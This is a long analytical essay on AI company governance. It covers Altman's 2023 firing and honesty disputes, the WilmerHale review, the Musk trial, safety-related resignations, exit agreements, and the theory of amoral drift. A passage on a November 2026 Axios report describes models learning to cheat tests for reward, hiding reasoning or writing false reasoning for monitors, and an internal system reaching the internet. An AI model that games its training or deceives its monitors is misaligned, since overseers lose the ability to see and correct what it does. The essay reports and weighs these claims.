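These papers are better evidence than recollections, because Sutskever and Amodei wrote them while they still worked with Altman. The two men also reached the same conclusion years apart. But neither was neutral. Sutskever was building a case for removing Altman, Amodei had lost arguments to him, and both now run competing companies. Marantz said that the memos contain no "smoking gun", and that the public would have heard about one long before.

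The interviews have a different weakness. NonZero Newsletter remarks on the article's "tons of anonymous attestations", and a reader cannot tell how many sources saw an incident themselves and how many heard about it from the same few colleagues. Farrow and Marantz did reject some of the claims they heard. They spent months investigating lurid rumours about Altman's private life, found no evidence for them, and traced some of the effort to spread them to intermediaries of Musk. According to The Decoder, many of the article's most critical details came from Altman himself.

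The incidents also vary widely in importance. Colleagues recalled that Altman claimed to be a champion table-tennis player but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. He says he was probably joking. In early 2026, Marantz said, Altman publicly supported Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, while privately negotiating for the same contract. A person can sincerely support a rival's limits and still want its customer, but Anthropic's staff could hardly have guessed from Altman's public support that he was seeking the contract.

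Farrow thinks Altman tells people what they want to hear, dislikes conflict and often believes what he is saying at the time, but does not see him as a villain. Whether Altman is sincere affects how harshly one should judge him, but it matters much less to a director, who needs to know whether a test took place and is misled as much by a sincere wrong answer as by a lie.

### What the law firm found

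The directors who took over in November 2023 had agreed to an investigation. On 8 December, a committee led by two of them, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of their findings and announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

According to that summary, the firing resulted from "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust". The lawyers ruled out concerns about product safety and security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners as causes. They faulted the old board for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. They found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

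People on both sides have read too much into the summary of WilmerHale's review. WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement, which said Altman was "not consistently candid", accurately described the directors' decision and reasons. So the directors fired him because they thought he was not candid with them, but the summary does not establish whether they were right. The finding that his conduct did not mandate removal is just as narrow. A board can have good grounds to dismiss someone without being obliged to do so, so the finding is consistent with both the firing and his return.

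Outsiders also cannot compare the summary with the evidence. OODA Loop (2024) reported that the lawyers had submitted a report which OpenAI did not publish. The New Yorker later found that the inquiry had produced no written report, according to Tech Brew. The blog post on Toner's interview notes in OpenAI's defence that companies seldom publish internal investigations. It adds that at least five directors presumably knew the findings and still thought Altman was the right chief executive. The post leaves open whether Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman four months earlier, agreed with them, but Taylor called the decision unanimous. If that included D'Angelo, he may have changed his mind about Altman's honesty or concluded that the company could not survive a second attempt to remove Altman.

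In May 2024 Toner and McCauley defended Altman's firing in The Economist, citing senior leaders who had told the board that he had created a "toxic culture of lying", as Business Insider reports. Taylor and Summers replied within days. They repeated WilmerHale's finding that worries about the pace of AI development had not caused the firing, and added that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of almost daily contact, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). They also said the board was taking "commensurate steps to ensure safety and security", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024).

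In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of OpenAI, argues that the first part of Taylor and Summers's reply rebuts a claim about safety that the old board had not made. He has a point, since Toner's complaint was about lying. The second part does answer her, and it comes from two people who worked closely with Altman. But they observed him in the months after a board had dismissed him for lack of candour, when he had good reason to be careful. Their experience is good evidence of how he behaved in early 2024, but weak evidence of how he behaved in the years before.

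### Altman's answer, in print and under oath

Altman called the New Yorker article "incendiary" in a blog post he wrote after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home the same week. He conceded part of the criticism. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes him as saying he was "not proud of being conflict-averse", which he said had caused great pain for himself and OpenAI, and "not proud of handling myself badly" in the conflict with the old board. He apologised to people he had hurt but did not say he had lied to anyone.

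Altman and OpenAI responded to some specific accusations. Farrow and Marantz reported that OpenAI's leaders had once discussed offering advanced AI to competing governments and playing them off against each other. OpenAI replied that this was one of many ideas it had considered for a time. Altman was also accused of recruiting people by promising caution and then abandoning it. He replied that he had adapted as circumstances changed. Marantz thought Altman must have been insincere either then or now. But a chief executive who once feared a technology and now sells it enthusiastically may have changed his mind without deceiving anyone.

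A month later Altman testified in Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman, Greg Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, and Altman's removal. Musk's lawyers spent much of the trial on Altman's 2023 firing, because Altman's defence depended partly on whether jurors believed him.

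The first question Altman faced in cross-examination was "Are you completely trustworthy?" He replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When Musk's lawyer said that business associates had called Altman deceptive and a liar, he said he had heard people say that. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and testified that OpenAI remained committed to its founding mission, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026).

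Altman also attacked Musk's motives, saying that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted control to pass to his children after his death. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) contrasts this with Musk's portrayal of himself as the defender of the original safety mission. If Altman was right, Musk's concern for honesty was partly a tactic in a fight over ownership. That would be a reason to distrust Musk, but it has no bearing on what Altman told his directors in 2023.

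The trial improved the evidence in one respect, because Toner was no longer alone in making the accusation publicly. McCauley also gave sworn testimony about the firing, and the jury heard from Sutskever and Mira Murati. Some of the most famous evidence proved very little. Fortune (2026) describes the many jokes about a text message Murati sent Altman in the days after his firing, "Sam this is very bad." She was answering his question about how things were going, so the message is not evidence of deceit.

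On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the final decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Altman had lied. Even a verdict on the merits might not have resolved the question of Altman's honesty, because Musk's claims were about OpenAI's nonprofit mission and the firing came up in the trial mainly as a reason to doubt Altman's word.

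### Misled about what?

The evidence that Altman misled the board is much stronger than the evidence that he misled it about safety. Several named people who worked closely with him have accused him of dishonesty, some in writing at the time and some later under oath. But most of the incidents described in detail concern who said what about a colleague, who owned a fund, or what OpenAI had promised a business partner.

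The evidence on safety is thinner. It includes Toner's claim about safety processes, Keach Hagey's account of what Altman told the board about safety review in 2022, and the allegation, mentioned by Farrow on the radio, that Altman deceived some directors and executives about the safety tests a product required. The New Yorker reported that the Superalignment team received only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power instead of the promised 20%, but the company's failure to keep that public pledge is different from misinforming a board.

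WilmerHale's finding that product safety did not cause the firing fits this explanation. A director who learns that the chief executive has misdescribed a safety review may decide that she can no longer rely on him, even if she has no fear of the product. The finding does contradict the stronger claim that the directors thought OpenAI's models were dangerous and removed Altman for that reason. Toner did testify that OpenAI's mission was "deeply related" to safety and that safety had a lower priority once the company had a for-profit arm, according to Courthouse News. But that is a complaint about priorities rather than honesty, since an entirely truthful chief executive could have set the same ones.

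Defenders of the honesty explanation can reply that it hardly matters what each falsehood was about. If a chief executive misstates small things for no obvious reason, his directors cannot know which of his reports on important matters to believe, and they have few other ways to check on safety. This is a good reason to check his reports, but it is weaker evidence that his safety reports were false, since someone who exaggerates his skill at table tennis may still be careful about test results.

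Some of the disagreement may also be more about standards than facts. Farrow said that in 2023 people in the industry had not decided whether to judge the head of an AI company like any other executive or to demand unusual integrity because of what he controls. By the ordinary standard, a successful chief executive who shades the truth to avoid quarrels might deserve a warning and closer supervision. Some of OpenAI's directors applied the higher standard and read Sutskever's memos as proof that Altman could not be trusted with a role that carried responsibility for humanity's future. Taylor and Summers could have accepted that many of the same incidents happened and still kept him.

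### One man or the institution

One objection to the honesty account applies whether or not Altman lied. Asking if he can be trusted accepts that one person should hold so much power and leaves only the choice of person to argue about. The host of *Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz on Sam Altman’s Trust Problem* asks whether we should trust "anyone" with that power, and what oversight would be needed if the real problem is structural. Farrow has suggested something similar about his own reporting, according to Katie Couric Media's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman and the Fight Over AI’s Future*, which says the story is about more than one executive.

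Arguments about character are also hard to settle. Altman's friends and enemies have traded anecdotes for years, which draws attention away from who should approve the release of a dangerous model. The honesty account has also so far been almost entirely about Altman at OpenAI. A more truthful chief executive would not have resolved the complaints of Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, or of two researchers who left Google DeepMind over military work.

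Those who think leaders' honesty matters can argue that oversight depends on accurate information. OpenAI's nonprofit board had unusually strong formal powers in 2023. If Helen Toner, a board member at the time, is right, it still could not do its job because it did not know what was going on. A regulator that relies on a company's own account of its tests could fail in the same way. Any governance structure therefore has to secure honest reporting, among other things, and the people designing it can ask how overseers would find out if the person reporting to them were wrong.

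Concerns about a leader's honesty can have institutional answers. After the WilmerHale review, OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, through which directors could in principle learn what the chief executive had left out. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus moves from Altman's character to the case for outside review, asking whether readers would want Altman alone to decide whether to release a model that could enable a massive biological or cyber attack. Toner and McCauley had accused Altman of dishonesty more directly than almost anyone. Writing in The Economist in 2024, they called for outside regulation to hold AI companies to account, rather than for a more honest chief executive, because they thought the companies could not be trusted to govern themselves.

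## What do resignations and leaks show about a company's priorities?

Employees see at first hand the work that directors only hear about. Much of what outsiders know about disputes inside AI companies therefore comes from people who resigned or who talked to reporters anonymously. Reporters tend to describe all such testimony as "safety concerns", but it can support three separate claims:

- Safety lost resources: the people working on it got fewer chips, staff or months than they needed, or than the company had promised. Budgets and allocation records could settle this.
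- Someone broke a rule: the company skipped a required test, ignored its own safety framework or broke the law. To show this, a witness needs the text of the rule and a record of what happened.
- The whole enterprise is too dangerous: nobody should build such models, or build them this fast, however careful the company is. This is a judgement about the future, and no internal document can prove it.

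An employee can believe one of these claims and reject the others. For example, someone who fears human extinction may work for a company that funds safety research generously and follows all its own rules.

### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020 with a group of colleagues, and they founded Anthropic. The usual explanation is that they thought OpenAI took safety too lightly. OpenAI said at the time only that the group planned a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes a May 2021 Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the split attributed it to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

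Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal later interviewed current and former employees of both companies. Her article, which Mint carried as *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI*, reports that the founders left over personal disputes about power and credit as well as over safety. Amodei had agreed to stay in 2018 on condition that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would not be in charge, then learned that Altman had told them they could fire him if he did a bad job. Amodei and his sister Daniela later kept Brockman off the language-model project. Amodei also complained that Altman underplayed his contribution, and he resented Brockman for discussing OpenAI's charter on a podcast after doing less work on it.

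According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, Hagey's reporting contains plenty of evidence for the official version. She did not conclude that safety was a pretext. The best-documented disagreement was over offering advanced AI to competing governments, an idea The New Yorker also reported. Five people told Kevin Roose of The Atlantic that in 2017, when OpenAI needed money, Brockman and Sutskever discussed a "Countries Plan" to auction rights to its future AGI. Amodei emailed Brockman and Sutskever that December to warn that the plan would feed an arms race and could lead to human rights abuses, according to 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese-language summary of Roose's article that quotes the email. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had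 never considered selling AGI to any country.

Amodei wrote that email three years before he left, so he cannot have written it to justify leaving. But he stayed for those three years, which suggests that the plan alone did not drive him out. According to Roose, he finally left because he distrusted the leadership, especially Altman. Amodei had started to record occasions when he felt misled. During the private testing of GPT-3, for example, he asked Altman for the list of approved customers, received one, and later said he had found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned.

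Anthropic benefits if people believe its founders left on principle, because it presents itself internally as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, while OpenAI benefits if the cause was wounded pride. 龙 counts seven people who left with Amodei. Amodei's quarrel with Brockman does not explain why they left too, though loyalty to Amodei might. The testimony fits the honesty account at least as well as the two-camp account, and none of it shows that a safety team lost resources or that anyone broke a rule.

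### Superalignment and its computing power

Jan Leike's resignation in May 2024 is the strongest case for the claim that safety lost resources, because OpenAI had given outsiders a figure to measure it by. In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under Sutskever and Leike and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date, to be used over four years.

Leike complained about the shortage of computing power and wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Days later Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing the promised amount.

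The New Yorker's later figure, 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, can't be compared directly with the pledge, because OpenAI promised a fifth of a fixed amount and its total was growing. As a made-up example, if OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and 200 by the following spring, it would have promised the team 20 units and given it two to four. That is far too little if OpenAI had to provide all 20 units at once, but only slightly too little if it could spread them evenly over four years, at five units a year. OpenAI never made clear which it meant. The reports of rejected requests are better evidence that the team got too little, because they don't depend on how the pledge is read.

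Leike had his own interests in the matter, since most heads of research teams want more chips than they get, and he joined Anthropic before the end of the month. But Altman did not dispute the complaint. He agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI then closed the team and moved its work into other research groups.

John Schulman also left for Anthropic to work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), but he wrote that August that a lack of support for this research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. He said the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. Counts of departing safety researchers often include him, although his own account gives no evidence that OpenAI neglected the research.

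Farewell messages are a poor guide to what people think, though Schulman may have meant his. When Sutskever resigned in the same week as Leike, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman's leadership, although the previous autumn he had compiled the memos accusing Altman of lying.

### What OpenAI's leavers had to sign

Some people who left OpenAI had a financial reason not to criticise the company. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, which could be most of what a long-serving employee owned.

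Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. He said the equity at stake made up about 85% of his family's wealth, and at the time he expected to lose it. That makes his refusal a costly signal, an act that would be expensive for someone who did not mean it.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the clause allowing this and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents containing such provisions, some of them signed by Altman. He may have signed without reading closely, but his signature made it harder to believe that he had not known. OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the ban on criticism and removed it from its standard exit papers.

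Piper had the contracts, so nobody had to decide whether an unhappy former employee was exaggerating. Few allegations against an AI company rest on such firm evidence. Anthropic admitted that summer that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar bans, and it released the people who had signed them. Google kept a lifetime ban in its contracts for longer, and its November 2026 change applied to new hires.

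On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that AI companies hold a great deal of information about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to share it with governments, so employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. They thought ordinary whistle-blower laws did little to help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and most of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

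The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked for a culture of open criticism, as long as employees protect trade secrets. Their most contentious request was that companies not punish employees who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. A company could object that this would let each employee decide when the channels had failed. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline.

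### Who leaves, and who talks

Public resignations can understate discontent, partly because of exit agreements and partly because people fear for their next job. Even an applicant who described an Anthropic job interview to Axios for *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) stayed anonymous to protect future job prospects. The interviewer had asked how the applicant would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety and its stock fell to zero. Anthropic evidently shares its critics' worry that staff with a lot of equity may find it hard to want the company to stop.

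But resignations can also overstate discontent, because unhappy people are more likely to leave. A hypothetical example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 think it neglects safety. In one year, 30 of those 100 leave, along with 45 of the other 900. Worried employees then make up 40% of those who left, though they were only 10% of the staff. If contracts and equity keep all but three of the 30 quiet, the public hears three warnings. It would hear the same number from a company with only ten worried employees if three of them left and were free to speak.

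A few public resignations are weak evidence of how many colleagues agree. Outsiders can judge a company's priorities better by what the witnesses say, what they gave up to say it, and whether anyone can check it than by how many witnesses there are.

### Two departures in February 2026

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, and Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in the same week. They had different complaints, but Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) presented that week's departures as warnings about the rising dangers of AI.

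In a New York Times essay summarised by Scripps News, Hitzig objected to advertising in ChatGPT, pointing out that users had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and careers. A company that sells advertising against such conversations has a reason to keep people talking and to influence them in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect. She compared this with the path Facebook had taken. OpenAI's decision to carry advertisements is public, so that part of her case doesn't depend on her inside testimony. The harm is less certain, and she wrote only that the erosion of OpenAI's principles "may already be underway". OpenAI did not respond to Scripps News, though it had earlier said it was looking for sustainable sources of revenue. Her essay is better evidence of a new commercial incentive than of a safety team losing out to commercial priorities.

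Sharma's letter is much vaguer. He wrote that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to make sure an organisation's values governed what it did. PC Gamer noted that much of the letter praised Anthropic. His unease deserves some weight because, as head of safeguards research, he was well placed to see values give way to other pressures. But he named no decision, project or rule, so the letter contained almost nothing that Anthropic could have confirmed or denied.

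### Jacob Coxon

Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not understood what was at stake for civilisation. In his view, people at Anthropic did understand, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no one else to do it responsibly, as Nolan reports.

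He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its rules, and he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). But he worried that a company under pressure to race would sooner or later cut corners. He also told CNN that current models could not cause human extinction, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He feared a future system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

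His testimony therefore supports the claim that the whole enterprise is too dangerous, but gives almost no support to the other claims. His job and his short stay at Anthropic also limited what he could observe. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a large amount of text, so he would have seen how fast models were improving but learned much less about how well safety reviews worked.

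Coxon's motives look better than those of most people who resign. He gave up his unvested Anthropic stock, whereas Axios presumes that earlier resigners, particularly from Google, had waited for theirs to vest. He also criticised OpenAI while he still held its shares. He was probably sincere, but his predictions could still be wrong.

Concerns about safety are more informative when employees who stayed share them, because people who leave are more likely to be discontented. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He said companies carry on partly because of commercial pressure and partly because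 they fear less responsible competitors.

Axios' editors, in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), called these warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but thought it reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. That access helps insiders judge what the newest models can do, but it helps much less in estimating the probability of extinction. Nolan notes that machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2022, most of whom had no such access, typically estimated a 10% chance of catastrophe through loss of control over AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, writes that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *'Gambling with our lives'*, but the size of the audience is not evidence that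 the warnings are correct.

Neither company answered Huamani at first. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic later said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It cited its tests for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and said it would welcome a lawful way for the industry to pace its releases together. Coxon had accused Anthropic of taking the gamble at all, which it could be doing even with the best safeguards in the industry, so its reply would better answer an accusation of carelessness.

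### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Axios published the broadest set of anonymous warnings so far. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

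Some of the report's statements are about the models themselves. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests, also teaches it to cheat when cheating earns a higher score. Researchers used to catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version for the people monitoring them. Outside testers could check this if the companies gave them access. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI has acknowledged, makes the sources more believable when they say such models are hard to contain.

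Other statements are about opinion inside the companies, and two dozen sources are weaker evidence for these than the number suggests. "Many employees" could mean 50 or 1,000. Some of the sources worked outside the two companies, and alarmed people have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier", with 1,386 signatures from across the industry, is better evidence that concern is widespread.

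The fear that executives will choose profits over safety concerns the companies' priorities most directly, but it has the least evidence behind it. Mills attributes it to researchers and employees with direct knowledge of what releasing the models could mean, several of whom also felt that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. The fear is a prediction about decisions that nobody had yet made. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the report names none of these employees and includes no executive's response to that particular charge.

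In response to the wider concern, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

OpenAI's recent conduct somewhat supports this. It had held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra, and it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026). Delays like these cost money, so they count against the idea that profit always comes first. But the September pause lasted less than two weeks and followed an incident in which an internal system reached the internet through a configuration error.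 We don't know how either company would treat a profitable model that had caused no incident.

### The missing broken rule

Hardly any of these witnesses say that a company broke a specific safety rule. The closest case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. Employees told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed the safety tests into about a week and had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had cut no corners, though it admitted that the launch was stressful for staff. A week may well have been too short, but OpenAI would have broken a rule only if one required longer testing. The complaint is better evidence that safety staff lacked time than that the company broke a rule.

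In two other disputes, OpenAI alleged breaches by its own employees. It accused Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov of leaking in 2024, and the three safety researchers it fired in 2026 of mishandling sensitive information. Companies have detailed secrecy rules and can dismiss people for breaking them, but they have fewer rules about safety and can rewrite those.

David Robinson criticised OpenAI's culture when he left in October 2026, and it is especially hard to show that a complaint about culture involves a broken rule. One former OpenAI safety employee wants AI companies to rely on safety experts from nuclear engineering and aviation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. In those industries, an investigator can compare what happened with a written procedure that the operator could not change on its own. At an AI company,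 an employee can watch safety work lose chips, time and influence for years without seeing anyone break a rule.

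## How can the pull of profit change a company's mission without anyone intending it?

According to the drift account, a company can lose its original purpose even if everyone in it follows the rules, tells the board the truth and wants the purpose to survive. People make choices that each look sensible, such as taking an investment or accepting shares as pay, but together these choices lead the company to put profit first. Replacing the chief executive would change little, because the successor would need the same investors and the same staff.

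The economists Hart and Zingales (2017) called this tendency "amoral drift" in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. They use a model to explain why even shareholders who care about harm to other people might sell a responsible company to someone who will run it irresponsibly.

### Why a reluctant shareholder sells

The company in the model can operate in a "clean" or a "dirty" way. The dirty way earns more but harms outsiders. The directors plan to stay clean, so the share price reflects the lower profits. A bidder who cares only about money then offers to buy the shares for more than they are worth under clean management but less than they would be under dirty management. He also announces that if he gets more than half of the shares, he will force out the remaining holders at a lower price.

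A shareholder who dislikes the bidder's plan but owns very little of the company will almost certainly not determine whether the bid succeeds. She is better off selling either way, because she can buy her shares back at the old price if the bid fails, and shareholders who held out get less if it succeeds. Hart and Zingales assume that people weigh damage only to the extent that they feel responsible for it, and she feels hardly responsible. She sells, the other shareholders reason the same way, and the bid succeeds even if most of them would have preferred it to fail.

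A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. A company has 1,000,000 shares. A bidder offers $10 per share above the market price and pays this premium only to owners who sell. His plan would do $50 million of damage to society, and every owner counts half of any damage she causes as her own loss.

A holder of 100 shares gains $1,000 by selling. If there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that her shares decide the outcome, she weighs that gain against one hundred-thousandth of $25 million, or $250, and sells. She would refuse only if the chance were higher than 1 in 25,000. Someone who owned the whole company would be certain to decide the outcome, so she would weigh $10 million against the full $25 million and refuse. Both owners have the same conscience and face the same plan, but they choose differently because the small holder has almost no influence over what happens.

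### Why she would vote the other way

Suppose the company puts the bid to a vote instead, and every holder receives the premium if a majority accepts. The small holder's vote now affects her own $1,000 only if it is the deciding vote. The 1 in 100,000 chance of that now applies to the money as well as the damage, so on average, voting yes earns her one cent and does $250 of damage.

| | Gain from agreeing | Damage she counts | Decision |
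|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of 100 shares, asked to sell | $1,000 | $250 | Sells |
| The same holder, asked to vote | $0.01 | $250 | Votes no |
| Sole owner, asked to sell | $10 million | $25 million | Refuses |

Hart and Zingales reach the same result by supposing that people vote as if their own vote will decide the matter, since it makes no difference otherwise. Their formula assumes a weaker conscience than the invented example does, because the shareholder counts damage only in proportion to her stake. If she owns one ten-thousandth of the company, she counts $2,500 of the $25 million when voting. That still outweighs $1,000, so she votes no. When she decides whether to sell, her small chance of affecting the outcome reduces the $2,500 to two and a half cents.

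The result depends on how people think about responsibility. A strict follower of Immanuel Kant would act only on a rule she could want everyone to follow, so she would ask what happens if all the holders sell, and might well refuse to sell. Hart and Zingales accept this but point out that such people would never free-ride on others or sell an overpriced car either, and most of economics would have to change to account for them.

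Some evidence supports the voting half of the model. In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales (2022) observed that shareholders had begun to push some companies toward environmental and social actions that might lower their market value.

### Why the drift goes one way

Hart and Zingales think rich idealists will rarely buy dirty companies to clean them up. In their example, a company earns $150 and causes $60 of pollution damage, but would earn $100 if it were clean. An owner who counts more than five-sixths of the damage, or $50, would vote to clean it up. But an outside buyer has to pay $150 for a company that will earn only $100 once it is clean. She loses $50, so every idealist would rather someone else paid. Takeovers can therefore turn clean companies into dirty ones, but not the reverse.

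This asymmetry depends on the assumption that the buyer gets no lasting satisfaction from her good deed. Hart and Zingales acknowledge that an earlier model by Baron includes that satisfaction, and that idealists in his model do buy dirty companies.

Hart and Zingales also concede that the unrestricted takeover market in their model is "a thing of the past in the United States". Court decisions in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, have made it hard to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price. Many companies also have a "poison pill", a defence that makes it ruinously expensive to buy a large stake without the board's consent, so a bidder in effect has to win a vote first. Hart and Zingales think some drift continues because directors and fund managers wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value. This belief is a much weaker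 force than a hostile bid, because a board can drop it after getting good legal advice.

### Staff and suppliers in place of shareholders

Nobody could have made such a bid for OpenAI in 2023, because a nonprofit with no shares controlled it. Two weeks after Altman's return, Tallarita (2023), a Harvard professor who studies corporate governance, argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* that the profit motive had influenced OpenAI anyway, through Microsoft's plan to hire Altman and his colleagues. According to Matteo Gatti's review of the article in Jotwell, Tallarita regarded this as much like buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. OpenAI's restrictions applied only to OpenAI, so its staff could take their knowledge to a company that had none.

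Tallarita also argues that even if lawyers could write a contract that completely stopped a company from pursuing profit, investors would prefer to fund competitors that had not ruled it out. The company would keep its mission but might not have the money to carry it out. Board Agenda quotes him as saying that a "waterproof solution" to amoral drift might be possible but that no corporate planner had yet come up with one. He thought the best hope for private governance was to make safety profitable, and he expected that governments would have to deal with catastrophic risks.

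*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, says the pressure comes from superstakeholders, meaning employees or suppliers with a large stake in the company's future profits. An employee who receives only a salary has reason to be cautious, because a reckless strategy could put her out of work. A supplier waiting for payment also wants its customer to stay solvent. Shares give both a reason to accept more risk, because they would gain a great deal if a gamble succeeded. Start-ups pay in shares anyway, because they have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them.

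OpenAI's staff had a lot to gain financially. A share sale that closed in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up 176% from $29 billion a year earlier (the chapter's figure is nearly 300%). Staff also had little reason to fear unemployment, since other companies were competing to hire people with their skills.

Microsoft was both an investor in OpenAI and a supplier to it. Much of its investment is thought to have been credits for its cloud computing, and Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its access to servers. OpenAI and Anthropic had designed their structures to resist pressure from ordinary shareholders, though they had very few, and had given equity to people who could halt their work. On this reading, the employees' letter of November 2023 and Microsoft's job offers did to OpenAI's board what a hostile bid does in the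 original model. The chapter says it "can only speculate" about what happened inside the company.

The superstakeholder version keeps Hart and Zingales's term but changes the mechanism. In their model, a shareholder sells because she cannot affect the outcome, but Microsoft could affect it. Someone with that much power in the original model feels responsible for the damage and may refuse to cause it. The superstakeholder version must therefore also assume that Microsoft and the employees cared more about their returns than about the nonprofit's mission, or saw no conflict between the two.

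An individual employee's position was closer to the small shareholder's. Her refusal to sign would not have saved the board, and if her colleagues had left for Microsoft, her OpenAI shares would have lost most of their value whether or not she had signed. Employees who cared about safety might have signed for that reason, but nobody has shown that any did.

The chapter proposes remedies that would change what superstakeholders stand to gain. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety targets over three years and fewer if it had accidents. But safety is hard to measure, whoever measures it would control people's pay, and some dangers may take decades to appear. Alternatively, a company could borrow cheaply from lenders who share its mission and use the money to pay staff and suppliers in cash. If it abandoned the mission, the loans would turn into shares and reduce everyone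 else's stake. This would penalise drift directly, but few lenders would accept low returns on the sums that AI companies need.
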